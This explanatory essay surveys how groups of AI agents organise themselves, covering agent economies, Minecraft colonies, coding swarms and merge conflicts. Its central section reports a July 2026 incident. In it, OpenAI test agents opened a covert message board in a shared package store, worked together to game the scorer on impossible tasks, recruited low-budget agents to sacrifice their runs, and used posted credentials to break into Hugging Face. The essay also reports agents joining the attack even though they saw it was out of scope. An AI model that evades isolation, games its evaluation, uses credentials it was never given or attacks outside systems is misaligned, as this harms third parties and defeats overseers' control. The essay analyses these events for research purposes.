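They tested the economy on five kinds of task. In the maths test, each agent could write only short outputs, about 128 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, while the "complete" agent had no such limit. In the financial test, each agent had one of four research tools, while the complete agent had all four.

| Task | Economy, mean | Economy, best run | Complete agent |
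|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9% |
| Financial research | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0% |

On maths, Qi and colleagues emphasise the rise from 15.9 per cent before training to 57.0 per cent after it, but the second figure comes from the best run. The average run improved greatly but still did worse than one unrestricted agent. The starting score was low partly because the outputs were short.

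The economy had clearer advantages on other tasks. On a set of scientific research questions, it averaged 8.5 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for a rival system whose agents also improve by sharing experience. In designing computations for a chip, it reduced a combined measure of energy and delay to 39.3, compared with 43.1 for a complete agent using the same model. On a problem about moving data between computers, its cost averaged 673 over three attempts, compared with 930 for a program that improves code by evolution.

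The auction may account for only a small part of this success. When Qi and colleagues removed it from the financial test, the mean score fell from 52.5 to 48.0 per cent. The score fell to 33.5 per cent without copies of rich agents, and to 26.0 per cent without new agents based on failed ones. Most of the gain seems to come from selecting and rewriting prompts. The complete agent did not have its prompt rewritten in the same way, so the comparison does not show how much having several agents helps.

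Qi and colleagues prescribed most of the division of labour. They started the maths economy with planners, executors and verifiers, and limited each financial agent to one tool. Selection determined how many agents of each kind survived, what their prompts contained and which agent followed which.

Qi and colleagues came closer to testing whether specialists can compete with a generalist. They added a generalist with access to all four tools to the financial economy. It multiplied briefly after about eleven tasks and then shrank back to a single agent, while the groups specialising in company filings and web search grew to between five and eight agents each. The researchers report that the specialists developed precise rules for their own tools, while the generalist's prompt filled with broad instructions. This is evidence that specialists can outcompete a generalist, though they had a head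 start because the economy began with them.

The system makes every transfer, so agents also cannot withhold payment or make private deals. But Qi and colleagues recognise that colluding agents could survive. Payments within a cartel cancel out, so bankruptcy removes its members only if the cartel as a whole loses money in dealings with outsiders.

### Elections and laws

In other experiments, agents share a resource that regrows, such as fish in a lake, and each decides how much to take. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, found that groups with elected leaders had 55.4 per cent higher welfare and lasted 128.6 per cent longer than groups without leaders. This shows that agents can make good use of a leader, but because the researchers prescribed the elections, it does not show that agents would create the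 role themselves.

Agents had more freedom in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026). They could write laws as short programs, which the game carried out once the group enacted them. In one run, agents using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 introduced a progressive tax and a welfare payment for anyone below the poverty line. The game included the ability to legislate, but the agents chose the content of the laws.

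One of their laws limited the harvest when few agents remained. For example, if only one agent was left and the stock was below 20, that agent could take no more than the poverty line. In their notes in the program, the agents explained that this would let the stock grow until the game allowed a second agent. But the game had no population growth, so saving could not have brought one, though the limit might still have protected the stock. The agents probably took the idea that the population could grow from accounts of populations recovering, or from other games.

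Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village* describes an earlier Minecraft village where familiar institutions also appeared. Some agents became leaders or priests, used emeralds as money or bribed their neighbours. Payoffs could explain the currency, but the priesthood more likely came from human text in the models' training data.

### Fifty agents and a directory

In late October 2026, researchers at Olam Labs and at Y Combinator Labs, part of the start-up investor Y Combinator, ran a larger test of what agents add by themselves. They placed 50 agents for three hours in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials, build shelters and face monsters at night. They called the experiment Civ50 and published it in the report *Agents in Games*, according to PlayGround.ru's *Ученые поручили 50 агентам ИИ построить цивилизацию в Minecraft*.

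All 50 agents used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado* gives the fullest account of what the researchers provided. The only general instruction was to build a thriving civilisation. Agents could explore, build, run programs and send messages, and had a directory of all agents and a shared space for documents and plans. The researchers gave them no offices, leader or system of government.

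Within 90 seconds, the agents had cut down nearly every tree within reach. Ada became their leader almost immediately. Hers was the first name in the directory, and 46 of the other 49 agents sent their first direct message to her. She planned the settlement and began to decide who should build what and where to store supplies. Others asked her permission before acting.

The agents made the same choice without seeing one another's choices. If each had written to a random member of the group, Ada would have received one first message on average instead of 46. This conformity settled who would lead without an argument, but it also hinders division of labour. Agents that react identically will all cut trees or all ask the same agent for work until something such as a persona or an assignment distinguishes them.

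Ada received 616 direct messages in three hours, an average of one every 17.5 seconds. The reports do not compare the time her answers saved with the time the others spent asking and waiting.

On the first night, monsters killed 22 agents before the twentieth minute, as Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* reports, and the total eventually reached 34. Agents that died lost only their equipment and returned to the game at once, but the group still became very cautious. Ada later told everyone to stop digging and exploring far away, and to wait in lit, closed shelters for safe tasks.

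With so many agents indoors, food ran short. Ámbito reports that the group then created jobs for fishing, cooking, delivering food and watching the stores. An agent named Ines recorded who was hungry and what each chest contained. These jobs are the clearest sign of specialisation in Civ50, though three hours is a short time and the accounts do not measure how consistently agents kept to them.

Ada threw a cooked chicken to a hungry agent named Noor, a normal way to hand things over in Minecraft, but Esme picked it up and ate it. The group reviewed the accident and made a new rule that agents must put food in labelled chests and not throw it. The English word for throwing had appeared in 7 messages before the accident and appeared in 125 afterwards, 85 of which were warnings.

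Other rules and offices are harder to justify. Four agents spent 11 minutes each, 44 minutes in total, appointing one of them as the only agent allowed to apply one piece of fertiliser to one wheat plant, which takes a moment. Another agent, Bram, asked eleven others for string to make a fishing rod, then killed a spider to get some. By the time he had made it, he was too hungry to walk to the water, so he gave the rod away.

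Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that the colony never thrived. Its agents exchanged about 5,900 messages and had a clear leader, but they stayed hungry. Many of their rules did little to achieve the goal, which makes the instrumental explanation doubtful for much of their organisation. The researchers likened the agents to coding agents, which can also fixate on one step or role and become too cautious when something looks risky. Caution learned in training would explain why the agents hid from a danger that had few lasting consequences.

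As Berliner Zeitung points out, this was one run with one model. Researchers could repeat it and give each agent the directory in a different random order, which should spread first messages over the group. If most agents still ended up following one leader, the order of the list would have affected only who led, not whether a leader emerged. Researchers could also make death harmless and tell the agents so. Agents that were hiding for instrumental reasons should then go back outside.

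The same researchers compared models by having them compete in other games. In nine rounds of Bed Wars, in which each team defends its own base and attacks the other's, ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents beat ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents six times. In seven rounds of Mindustry, a game of factories and combat, 50 GPT agents beat 50 Claude agents six times. If the teams were equally good, a team named in advance would win at least six of nine games about 25 per cent of the time, and at least six of seven about 6 per cent of the time. It is therefore still uncertain which team is better.

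The researchers described the GPT agents as acting like a hive, dividing tasks and working together on shared goals. The Claude agents had a single leader but approved strategies through a system of proposals. Both teams in a game had the same number of agents and the same way to win, so the payoffs alone do not explain this difference in organisation, which probably came from the models' training.

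## The OpenAI agents' message board of July 2026

Civ50 and Agensh gave their agents ways to send messages. In July 2026, OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found one another and many began assigning work. Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR published the findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own technical report.

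OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a given software weakness into a working attack. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, a workspace sealed off from the others and a limited amount of computing. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents helped break into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how ExploitGym would score their work.

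The test's developers had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that could do their tasks needed others less. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked, so hard tasks may have led agents to it partly by giving them more time to find it.

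### A shared medium nobody had planned

All the agents could fetch software packages from one internal store and could create folders there that the others could see. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 had decided that its task was impossible. It had noticed traces of other agents in the store and realised that a folder name could serve as a message, so it posted a request for ideas.

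Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, an average of 22 each. After six hours there were 76 agents and 1,953 messages. The founder doesn't seem to have realised that it had started this activity, because it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment. It was partly right, since other agents had begun a separate board about five hours earlier without its knowledge. The founder's board soon became much more popular, which gave newcomers good reason to prefer it.

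METR sorted the messages from the period up to 13 July, mostly by their opening words.

| Kind of message | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as plans, claims and requests to wait | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

Only about 5 per cent of these messages were explicit coordination. Agents put more effort into coordinating than this figure suggests, since some assignments opened like ordinary replies and the count leaves out time spent reading and waiting. Still, agents mainly used the board to ask questions and share information. Agents with the same task sometimes formed teams, while larger projects involved dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks.

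### The founder's successor

About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent with the same task but a much larger remaining budget introduced itself to the founder. It asked for the founder's notes and promised credit and collaboration in return. The founder reasoned that the new agent could take over the research, and posted its findings as a file split over several messages. The new agent learned from these notes, for example, that the founder had already inspected one piece of source code, so it skipped that job.

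The founder thus chose a successor based on its budget, because a long-running agent could finish a project. Notes on the board let the successor continue where the founder left off. Without them, it would have had to repeat up to ten hours of work by the founder and dozens of other agents.

The founder also started the search that led to the attack, though it did not lead the attack itself. On the morning of 9 July it asked whether anyone had login credentials for Hugging Face, where it hoped to find useful data. About a day later, another agent found working credentials and posted them for everyone.

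### Assignments, recruiters and lanes

The successor soon became a coordinator. It decided to delegate instead of owning every project itself, and complained that agents were duplicating too much work. It sent hundreds of assignments, most of them about how to make the scorer pass agents whose tasks were impossible.

METR estimates that the successor sent roughly 10 per cent of all assignments during its active periods. Its share fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent by 11 July, as it became less active and other coordinators appeared.

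Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on, which let the successor influence many agents it never addressed. METR took a random sample of 30 agents and found that 9 had at some point received work that could be traced back to the successor. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent.

One project had several layers. Agents wanted to know how ExploitGym scored their work, but the scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer, and submitting ended the agent's run. A volunteer could arrange for information to reach the board after its run ended, at some risk to its own score. Several short-lived agents tried this on 9 July, and then the project lapsed. The successor read their reports, put a series of agents in charge of continuing the project, and told them to recruit volunteers. Attempts on 10 July failed. Early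 on 11 July, a recruit that had received help from at least six other agents obtained a small part of the information about scoring. Later agents relied on this result to plan further experiments, which makes the project a clear case of delegation.

Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, because they had less to lose if an experiment ended their run. Some recruiters applied considerable pressure. When one recruit tried to delay, another agent argued that the recruit had no score left to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that the recruit should honour its commitment. The recruit appears to have agreed, but METR could not confirm that it went through with the experiment.

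Budgets therefore helped determine who did what. Agents with plenty of time planned, recruited and kept projects going, while those near the end of their budgets took the risks. There were exceptions, including one agent that volunteered despite having a very large budget. METR doesn't say how many agents fitted the pattern, but different budgets could plausibly lead agents with similar abilities into different roles. OpenAI had set these budgets.

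The attack on Hugging Face had its own coordinators. After an agent found a way to extract data from the company's systems on 11 July, and another confirmed it, hundreds of agents left their other work to join the attack. Agents often specialised in particular parts of it, which they called lanes. Several agents, including JAN183411 and LILY, assigned others to lanes. JAN183411 became a coordinator after making a decisive breakthrough. The successor also sent some assignments, but seems to have lost interest when the agents it assigned found no link between its own project and Hugging Face.

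The lanes may not have lasted long enough to count as a division of labour. Most of the attack took place within a day, and METR did not measure how long agents stayed in one lane. Coordinators also changed quickly. One agent became important by founding the board, its successor by having time and good notes, and JAN183411 by making a discovery. In Civ50, by contrast, Ada probably became leader because her name came first in a directory.

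Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, and METR thinks that some outside process ended their runs. By that morning, all eleven agents that its analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone, and the attack lost momentum. The drop in activity is weak evidence of how much the other agents depended on the coordinators, because it could have several causes. Many workers disappeared too, and the attack had by then produced little of use for understanding the scorer.

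### Getting in one another's way

The agents were initially isolated from one another, so most of the interference between them arose only once they had a way to cooperate. Some of it was duplicated work, and some came from bad information. For example, one agent predicted when a wave of the agents' workspaces would restart and persuaded others to hurry their experiments, but nothing happened at that time.

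Shared information could also prevent harm. On 9 July, one agent urged another to try something that might permanently crash its workspace. The second agent announced the experiment and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents had worked out what probably happened and told everyone not to repeat the experiment.

To protect shared files, agents named owners who alone could change them. They posted HOLD to ask others to wait, STOP to end an activity and VETO to block a proposal. These rules sometimes worked well. In one team, the owner of an important file stopped responding just as the file disappeared from the shared store. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the ownership rule. It checked how long an agent had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

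Vetoes could also restrain agents. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked for consent on the board. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped it.

But no agent could enforce any of these rules. One agent noted that many others were ignoring a HOLD, but it kept respecting the HOLD itself. Another had told others to leave some shared files alone, then found that somebody had changed them and that its planned job would now run the wrong thing. It didn't know whether the other agent had been careless or hostile, and it decided to undo the change and post a VETO.

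A veto works only if those who might object have time to see the proposal. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Agents read the board between other jobs, so their silence was almost no evidence that they agreed. The agent that restored its team's file had done better by looking for a precedent before deciding how long to wait.

Some agents also took the absence of an objection as permission. One found credentials for a cloud computing service, saw no HOLD on them and concluded that it was free to find out what they gave access to. Agents had introduced HOLD to avoid collisions among themselves, and they had no authority to permit the use of somebody else's credentials.

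The message board's success made its main list of messages too long to read comfortably. On the evening of 9 July, when the list had reached 14 megabytes, one agent made a mailbox, a folder where others could leave messages for it, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. Minutes later it tried to reply to a third agent through that agent's mailbox, but the third agent didn't have one, so it had to use the main list.

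That third agent began to use the new mailbox about five hours later and made one of its own. Other agents then copied the arrangement, and one mailbox eventually held 124 entries. METR counted about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes by the end of 13 July. The first attempt failed and later ones succeeded with the same idea because a mailbox is useless until others write to it. The spread of mailboxes is some of the best evidence in this case that agents developed a convention on the board itself, because METR could trace it from one agent to another.

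Anyone could post under any name. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted as another agent by mistake and set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents responded by signing their messages. Each published a cryptographic key that others could use to check whether later messages came from whoever had published it. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages.

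A signature could prove that the same agent was still using a name, but not that the agent had a right to it. Checking signatures took effort, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it. Agents that found the board after 13 July still adopted signing from earlier agents, so a convention could spread to newcomers through writing.

### Did it pay to help?

The instrumental explanation is that agents worked together because it improved their own chances of passing. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most newcomers. An agent could have several motives.

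| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program that their task concerned | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours | 21 |

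METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. If they are roughly right, nearly every agent expected to find something that could help with its own task, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. This supports the instrumental explanation of what the agents were looking for.

It doesn't explain why so many of them took part. The attackers were likely to post whatever they learned on the board, where an agent that had stayed out could read it. One more attacker among 700 would hardly have changed what the group found. As with the upkeep of A's script, a selfish agent weighs its own benefit, *b*, against its own cost, *c*. Here *b* was tiny for each additional agent, so we might expect most to wait and free-ride.

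METR noticed no free-riding of this sort. Agents often joined an existing project without considering whether it would help with their own task. But an agent with an impossible task and a large budget had little else to do, so it had no reason to save effort by free-riding. One agent remarked that its large budget left it free to do exploratory research. If *c* was close to zero, even a small chance of benefit could justify joining.

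METR also searched less thoroughly for free-riders than for helpers. It ran twelve searches over its full set of transcripts, including one for agents that helped others without clear benefit to their own task, but none for free-riding. A small fraction of agents stayed focused on their own tasks, and an agent that read a lot and wrote little would have been easy to overlook.

Trade was rare as well. In one of the few cases METR found, two agents agreed to look after each other's files in the shared store so that the files would survive if either agent stopped running. Agents usually gave their discoveries away. They may have been generous, or they may have had little to bargain over, because a general method for passing impossible tasks would have helped all of them. They also had less reason than usual to rely on promises of future favours, because any agent's run could end at any moment.

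Self-interest less easily explains why some agents risked their own runs. A volunteer whose run ended could not use what the others learned, so its *b* was zero. Some recognised this. One called it altruistic to arrange for information to reach the board after its exit, since it would never see the result. The volunteer with the very large budget worried about forfeiting its chance, then decided that the chance was near zero anyway and that sacrificing itself was rational.

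That reasoning shows that many volunteers thought they were giving up little. The agent that had first proposed these experiments withdrew from its own experiment minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the small benefit to others. Willingness to help therefore seems to have depended partly on how much an agent risked. But an agent that cares only about its own score would be indifferent to helping others even when it has nothing to lose. Something else must have led the volunteers to help, such as concern for peers, a habit of doing what another agent asks, or pressure from recruiters.

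Many volunteers also misjudged what they would lose by volunteering. Within hours of the board's opening, agents had found a way to work out the answers that the scorer expected. A paper about ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its answer. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so agents could have passed by submitting those answers. Some volunteers probably gave up a task they could have passed so that they could study this nonexistent check.

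The board spread this false belief very effectively. An agent could test it by submitting, but submitting ended its run, so the result came too late to help that agent. As with exploration in Rogers's paradox, the group needed someone to check, but each agent was better off if another agent did it.

Conformity probably contributed too. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90 per cent joined. One reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, but that the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. METR found that agents often recognised the attack as out of scope and sometimes raised ethical objections, but that doing so seldom changed what they did. One agent refused to join. Only a quarter of the 100 joiners mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, so most of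 the rush towards Hugging Face looks more like copying than delegation.

### What the agents had learned in training

OpenAI's report gives reason to think that much of this helpfulness came from training. OpenAI trains its frontier models to communicate with one another through an official collaboration tool, which lets a model launch a small number of subagents and delegate tasks to them. It also trained the research model for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other abilities.

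The models also learned to collaborate in ways OpenAI had not planned. In rare cases during training, agents used improvised channels when the official tool was switched off, and the training reinforced this. Agents had been leaving one another notes in the same kind of software store since May, and OpenAI trained the research model during that period. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training with the official tool, where working with other agents helped. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply.

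This makes the board poor evidence that agents with no experience of cooperation will invent it. These agents had learned that other agents might be present and that contacting them could be useful. The official tool also gave them a model of layered organisation, in which one agent divides up work and others report back. According to METR, one researcher noted that the agents' training in collaboration could explain why they treated requests on the board as instructions. The agents' training text would also have included many software projects with owners and reviewers.

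OpenAI's explanation accounts less well for other parts of the case. With the official tool, an agent delegates parts of its task to a few subagents it has launched. On the board, hundreds of agents with different tasks accepted work from agents that had not launched them. Unlike the Agensh prompt, their task instructions did not ask them to cooperate. Training in delegation would also not determine which of many similar agents became a coordinator. That seems to have depended on budgets, discoveries and the order in which agents arrived.

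Incentives evidently mattered too. Agents with solvable tasks came from the same models, but their tasks rarely came up on the board. Training may have made agents ready to cooperate, and impossible tasks may have given them a reason to. Long budgets gave them time to do it.

A rough comparison of the two models also points to training. METR's main set of transcripts from the board contained 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If 95 per cent of about 700 attackers were copies of the research model, then roughly 62 per cent of its agents on the board joined the attack, compared with 29 per cent of the Sol agents. The research model's extra training in persistence and collaboration could explain the difference, but the two groups may also have had different budgets or been active at different times. A proper test would give both models the same tasks, budgets and starting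 times, and compare each with a version that had never trained with the collaboration tool.

### How far to trust the account

METR had good records of who wrote what. It worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and from more than 70,000 messages and files. In a random sample of 100 messages, METR's AI agents traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely author.

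Its interpretation of these records is less secure. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, did most of the analysis and produced over a thousand pages. METR found that the model made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated they were. This last bias is especially relevant to a study of organisation. METR ran separate searches for large joint projects and for team structures, but had no time to read much of the resulting analysis. Much of the published evidence about roles therefore consists of selected episodes.

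METR also had no control group. It did not run the same tasks without a board, or with a single agent that had the group's notes and total computing power. METR judged that the agents using the board reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, and some experiments did require one agent to learn from another that had already stopped. But METR acknowledges that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

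In the period that METR studied, the agents never found a general way to make the scorer pass impossible tasks, which was the main goal they had set themselves. Many runs ended suddenly, so nobody knows whether they would have succeeded with more time. They achieved a considerable amount, including a break-in at another company, but the break-in is not evidence that the way they organised themselves served their main goal.

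### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed with METR on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern or how well OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

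Some of the removed details would help to explain how the agents organised themselves. OpenAI withheld the agents' exact budgets, which seem to have influenced who led and who took risks. It also limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had included more than a hundred. METR had to paraphrase the rest, so readers cannot always judge for themselves what an agent meant.

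METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. It also discloses that its staff knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting and editing. METR stands by its conclusions and praises OpenAI for sharing so much data, including additional transcripts that OpenAI provided when the investigators pointed out gaps.

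Outsiders had called for more openness before METR and OpenAI agreed these terms on 29 July. One question in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) was how the AI had rationalised its behaviour, and METR's report largely answers it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The terms were restrictive by that standard, because thirty excerpts are too few for other researchers to repeat the analysis.

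A critic's account in OODA Loop's *What Happened* accuses OpenAI of training models, before the attack, on the basis of a message board where the models had shared information on how to hack and cheat. OpenAI's own report confirms that training reinforced the use of improvised channels, though it describes the cases as rare. The agreed terms kept METR from investigating how often this happened and how much it contributed to the events of July. For now, the detailed evidence on both questions comes from OpenAI's review of its own training runs.

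## Reports from working agent teams and open agent networks

METR could study OpenAI's message board only after the event. Developers who run agent teams for their own projects can change the set-up and try again, but they tend to change several things at once and report few measurements. Researchers have also studied code repositories and a social network where thousands of people let their agents act freely.

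### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The job took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 of computing. The compiler had 100,000 lines and could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

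The team had no coordinator and no way to send messages. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after it to a folder in the shared Git repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git's synchronisation forced the second to pick another. Agents began each session with no memory of earlier ones, so they kept notes on progress and failed approaches.

This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could fix a different failure. Once the compiler passed 99 per cent of the tests, each agent worked on getting a different open-source program to compile.

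The agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, which was one huge job. All of them hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so having sixteen agents didn't help. Carlini doesn't explain why the claim files failed to prevent this. A likely reason is that a claim file diverts other agents only if there is another task for them to take, and the kernel was a single task, equivalent to a single site in the congestion models.

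Carlini used GCC, an established compiler that he could trust, to get the agents working in parallel again. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault lay in that selection, and the agent could narrow it down further. If 20 of 2,000 files trigger bugs and each agent tests a random 100, each agent encounters one bug on average, and two agents encounter the same bug only about 5 per cent of the time. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and finding these took a further search.

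The agents divided separable work without a coordinator, but Carlini supplied the rule for claiming tasks and found the way to split the kernel. He also assigned the specialist roles, such as one agent to remove duplicate code and another to write documentation, so the project provides little evidence about whether roles would have emerged without him.

### Equal agents that waited for a lock

Cursor, which sells coding tools, reported less success with equal agents in Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026). Agents read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock was supposed to let only one agent claim a task at a time, but agents held it too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it. Twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three and spent most of their time waiting.

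If every agent in a team must hold the same lock for a third of its working cycle, the team can never do more than three agents' worth of work, however large it is. Cursor's figures would fit agents holding the lock for between a third and a half of each cycle. Carlini's agents had a separate claim file for each task, so a long task did not stop other agents from claiming different tasks. This may be why claiming worked in Carlini's project and failed in Cursor's, although the models also differed.

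Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This reduced the waiting, but agents still made small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, a longer account from February, Lin says the agents were avoiding conflict with one another. That would be an instrumental reason, since a large change is more likely to conflict with another agent's work. Lin later suggested that a similar habit came from training, because agents had learned from working with people on existing code not to touch its core. Cursor reports no test that would distinguish between these explanations.

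### Planners and workers

Cursor's developers then assigned roles, and needed several attempts to find a workable arrangement.

| Design | Main problem reported |
|---|---|
| Equal agents with a shared file | Waiting, confusion and avoidance of hard tasks |
| Planner, lead agent, workers and a judge | The slowest worker held everyone up, and plans were hard to revise |
| One lead agent that also planned | It had too many duties, stopped at random, did workers' jobs itself and declared the project finished too early |
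| Planners that could appoint sub-planners, with separate workers | Cursor kept this design, though planners sometimes duplicated work |

In the final design, a planner splits up the job but writes no code. It can hand part of its area to a sub-planner, which can delegate in turn. Workers do not communicate with each other. Each works on its own copy of the code and reports to the planner that requested the task. This layered delegation spared workers from having to coordinate at all.

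Cursor used the system to build a web browser, producing over a million lines of code in about a week. Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). In an interview on Simon Willison's blog, Cursor said the system divided the tasks well enough that most contributions did not conflict.

Lin calls the resemblance to human software teams emergent because nobody had explicitly trained the models to work this way. By the definition used here, the layers were not emergent, because developers imposed them after self-organisation had failed. The agents did influence the number of layers, since they decided when to appoint sub-planners. The prompt also had a strong effect on planners, which created only a few tasks when told to create "many tasks" but behaved very differently when told to create 20 to 100.

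The failure of the flat design suggests that helpful roles don't always emerge. A coordinator would apparently have helped these agents, and they were free to produce one, but none took responsibility for the whole project. However, this evidence comes from particular models using a lock that worked badly. Agensh later ran up to 1,024 equal agents on a newer model without a coordinator, and some of them became integrators without being told to.

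Cursor had also tried a single integrator, but removed it because it became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. Several integrators working in parallel, as in Agensh, would avoid this. The value of a central role can therefore depend on how many agents fill it.

### Layers that still collided

The interference continued even with layers. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026) compared Cursor's earlier layered system with an improved one on the task of rebuilding the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. Both systems had the same models and time budget, so the comparison is more informative than the earlier accounts.

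With the model Grok 4.5, the old system recorded more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor stopped it just under two hours in. One file accounted for 7,771 of them and had been changed by 1,173 agents. Planners who were unaware of each other also duplicated work, and the project ended up with three packages for SQL, the database query language. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours, and at most 47 in any one file.

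This comparison somewhat overstates the new system's improvement, because the new system also made far fewer changes. The old run submitted 68,000 changes in about two hours, with roughly one conflict per change. The new run submitted about one-seventieth as many over the same period. If it continued at that pace, it would have had up to one conflict for every two changes. Much of the fall in conflicts therefore came from submitting fewer changes, although Lin argues that most of the old system's changes were wasted effort.

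After four hours, the new system's runs with different models passed 73 to 85 per cent of a hidden set of tests, compared with 11 to 77 per cent for the old system. All the new system's runs eventually passed every test.

Cursor had made many improvements at once, and Lin does not report what each contributed. Planners recorded decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent settled merge conflicts. When a worker reported that a file had grown too large, the system blocked further changes until another agent had split it up. Cursor's software could therefore enforce a pause, whereas agents on OpenAI's message board could only ask others to respect a HOLD or VETO.

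Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because agent fleets have become one of its core products, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. The Decoder reported the company's figures but did not rerun the test. Outsiders can inspect the code Cursor published from one run, but the code alone doesn't show how the agents organised themselves.

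### Conflicts in public repositories

Many agents work in the same repository without belonging to a team. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents. The data cover December 2024 to July 2025, so they predate the models in the projects above. Almost 80 per cent of the requests were open at the same time as another agent-written request in the same repository.

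Xu and colleagues took one such pair from each of 747 repositories and tried to merge the two changes. The results for the 716 pairs they could test were as follows.

| Pair | Pairs tested | Conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the same coding product | 601 | 19.8% |
| From different products | 115 | 41.7% |

If each pair of open changes had an independent 20 per cent chance of conflict, a change would have about a 67 per cent chance of conflicting with at least one of five others. In about 42 per cent of the reported conflicts, one agent had deleted a file that the other had changed, or both had created different versions of the same file.

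Xu and colleagues did not control for differences between repositories that use two products and the rest, so their results don't establish that agents from different companies coordinate worse. Repositories that use two products may differ in size or activity, and their owners may sometimes give both products the same job to compare the results. The study also tested only whether Git could combine the text, so a pair that merged cleanly could still produce a broken program.

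In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) checked agents' changes against the main version of the code instead of against one another. Of 107,026 pull requests, 27.67 per cent conflicted. The rate was about 10 per cent for the smallest changes, typically two lines long, and about a third for those of 46 to 185 lines. This is some evidence that Cursor's agents could avoid conflict by making small changes.

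The study left out requests that had been merged successfully, which probably raises the conflict rate. It does not identify which person or agent made the other change in each conflict. It also had no human comparison group. Ogenrwot and Businge cite an earlier study of 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20 per cent of merges needed manual work. The measures differ too much to compare directly, but frequent conflict is not unique to AI agents.

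### People behind the agents on Moltbook

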